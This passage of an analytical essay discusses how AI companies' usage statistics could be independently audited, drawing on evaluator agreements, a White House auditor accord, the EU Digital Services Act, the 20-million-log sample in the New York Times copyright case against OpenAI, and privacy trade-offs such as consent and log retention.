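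Some of the terms would still suit an audit of usage figures. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Under a rule like that, OpenAI couldn't withhold its work classifier's error rate just because it was embarrassing.

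The auditors promised under the White House accord also have a different task, because the published commitments concern safety controls. A company could meet all of them without letting anyone check its usage statistics. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

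Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator must approve the researchers and their project, which must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health, minors or elections. The company can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

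Researchers could plausibly use Article 40 to check how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. A check of the work share would be much harder to justify, because that figure has no obvious link to those risks. In either case, researchers could request ChatGPT data only for the parts of the service that the Commission has designated.

### The chat logs in the copyright case

The copyright litigation is the closest outsiders have come to doing their own count of private conversations. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT repeats their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually agreed to 20 million, according to OpenAI (2025). They chose almost all of these from a list OpenAI gave them.

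In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

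Experts for both sides then searched the 20 million conversations for copied text. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012%. It says experts for The Times and the Daily News papers found a rate of 0.00011%, or about 22 cases. OpenAI also quotes a rate of 0.000002% for The Intercept. That would be less than half of one conversation in 20 million, so the rates can't all have been calculated on the same basis.

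Experts working for opposing sides produced the two main counts, which are very close. No published usage statistic has been tested this way. But copied text is much easier to recognise than work-related use, and even counts of copied text depend on the definition. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft found 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. Microsoft found only 24 responses that met a stricter test.

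The close match also doesn't show that the sample was sound. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, replaced millions of those the publishers had requested, and removed so much text from the rest that they were "unusable". If these allegations are true, the log was incomplete, the sample wasn't the one the publishers chose, and removing the text could have hidden some of the copying. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI had earlier said that it compresses old logs because of their volume, and denied breaking an agreement to produce the whole sample.

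The court order covers evidence about copyright, not usage statistics. The publishers' experts could in principle estimate from the same conversations what share of use is for work, but they received the conversations for the lawsuit, under a protective order.

### Privacy objections and replies

OpenAI argued in the litigation that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. Its examples of what people discuss with ChatGPT included letters to a partner, their immigration status and their finances. The company offered to search for relevant conversations and hand over only those. That might be enough for a copyright case, but an auditor checking a usage statistic needs a random sample that includes the irrelevant conversations.

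Stein gave more weight to the publishers' need for evidence. He reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and that OpenAI had kept them legally, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users. This is a strong objection to handing over whole conversations, since someone who lets a company store a chat hasn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it. Removing names doesn't fully solve this problem.

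An audit of the work share would be far less intrusive. It would need about 2,000 messages, or at most about 22,000 if annotators also read the ten messages before each one. The annotators could work on the company's premises, take no copies, and release only the totals. They would still read some private messages from people who never chose them as readers, but the number is tiny compared with 20 million conversations.

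Asking each user for permission would be fairer, but it could make the estimate unreliable. If 20% of the selected users refused and 30% of the remaining messages were about work, the true share could be from 24% to 44%. A company could instead tell all users that auditors may read a few messages and let them opt out in advance. It would then have to exclude anyone who opted out from the published figure too, as OpenAI already does with users who opt out of training.

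The privacy objection is stronger for conversations about suicide or psychosis. An efficient audit would select the most sensitive messages, and users could be seriously harmed if they were identified. But errors in the figures on these conversations also matter more, because regulators may use those figures to judge whether a chatbot is safe. A reasonable compromise would be to let only clinicians with a duty of confidentiality read the messages, and to publish only the error rates.

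Of these checks, confirming that a log is complete conflicts most directly with privacy. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. To make a usage statistic checkable, a company wouldn't need to keep the messages themselves. It could erase a message and its random number but keep the fingerprint computed from them, so that an auditor could count the deleted messages without being able to read them.
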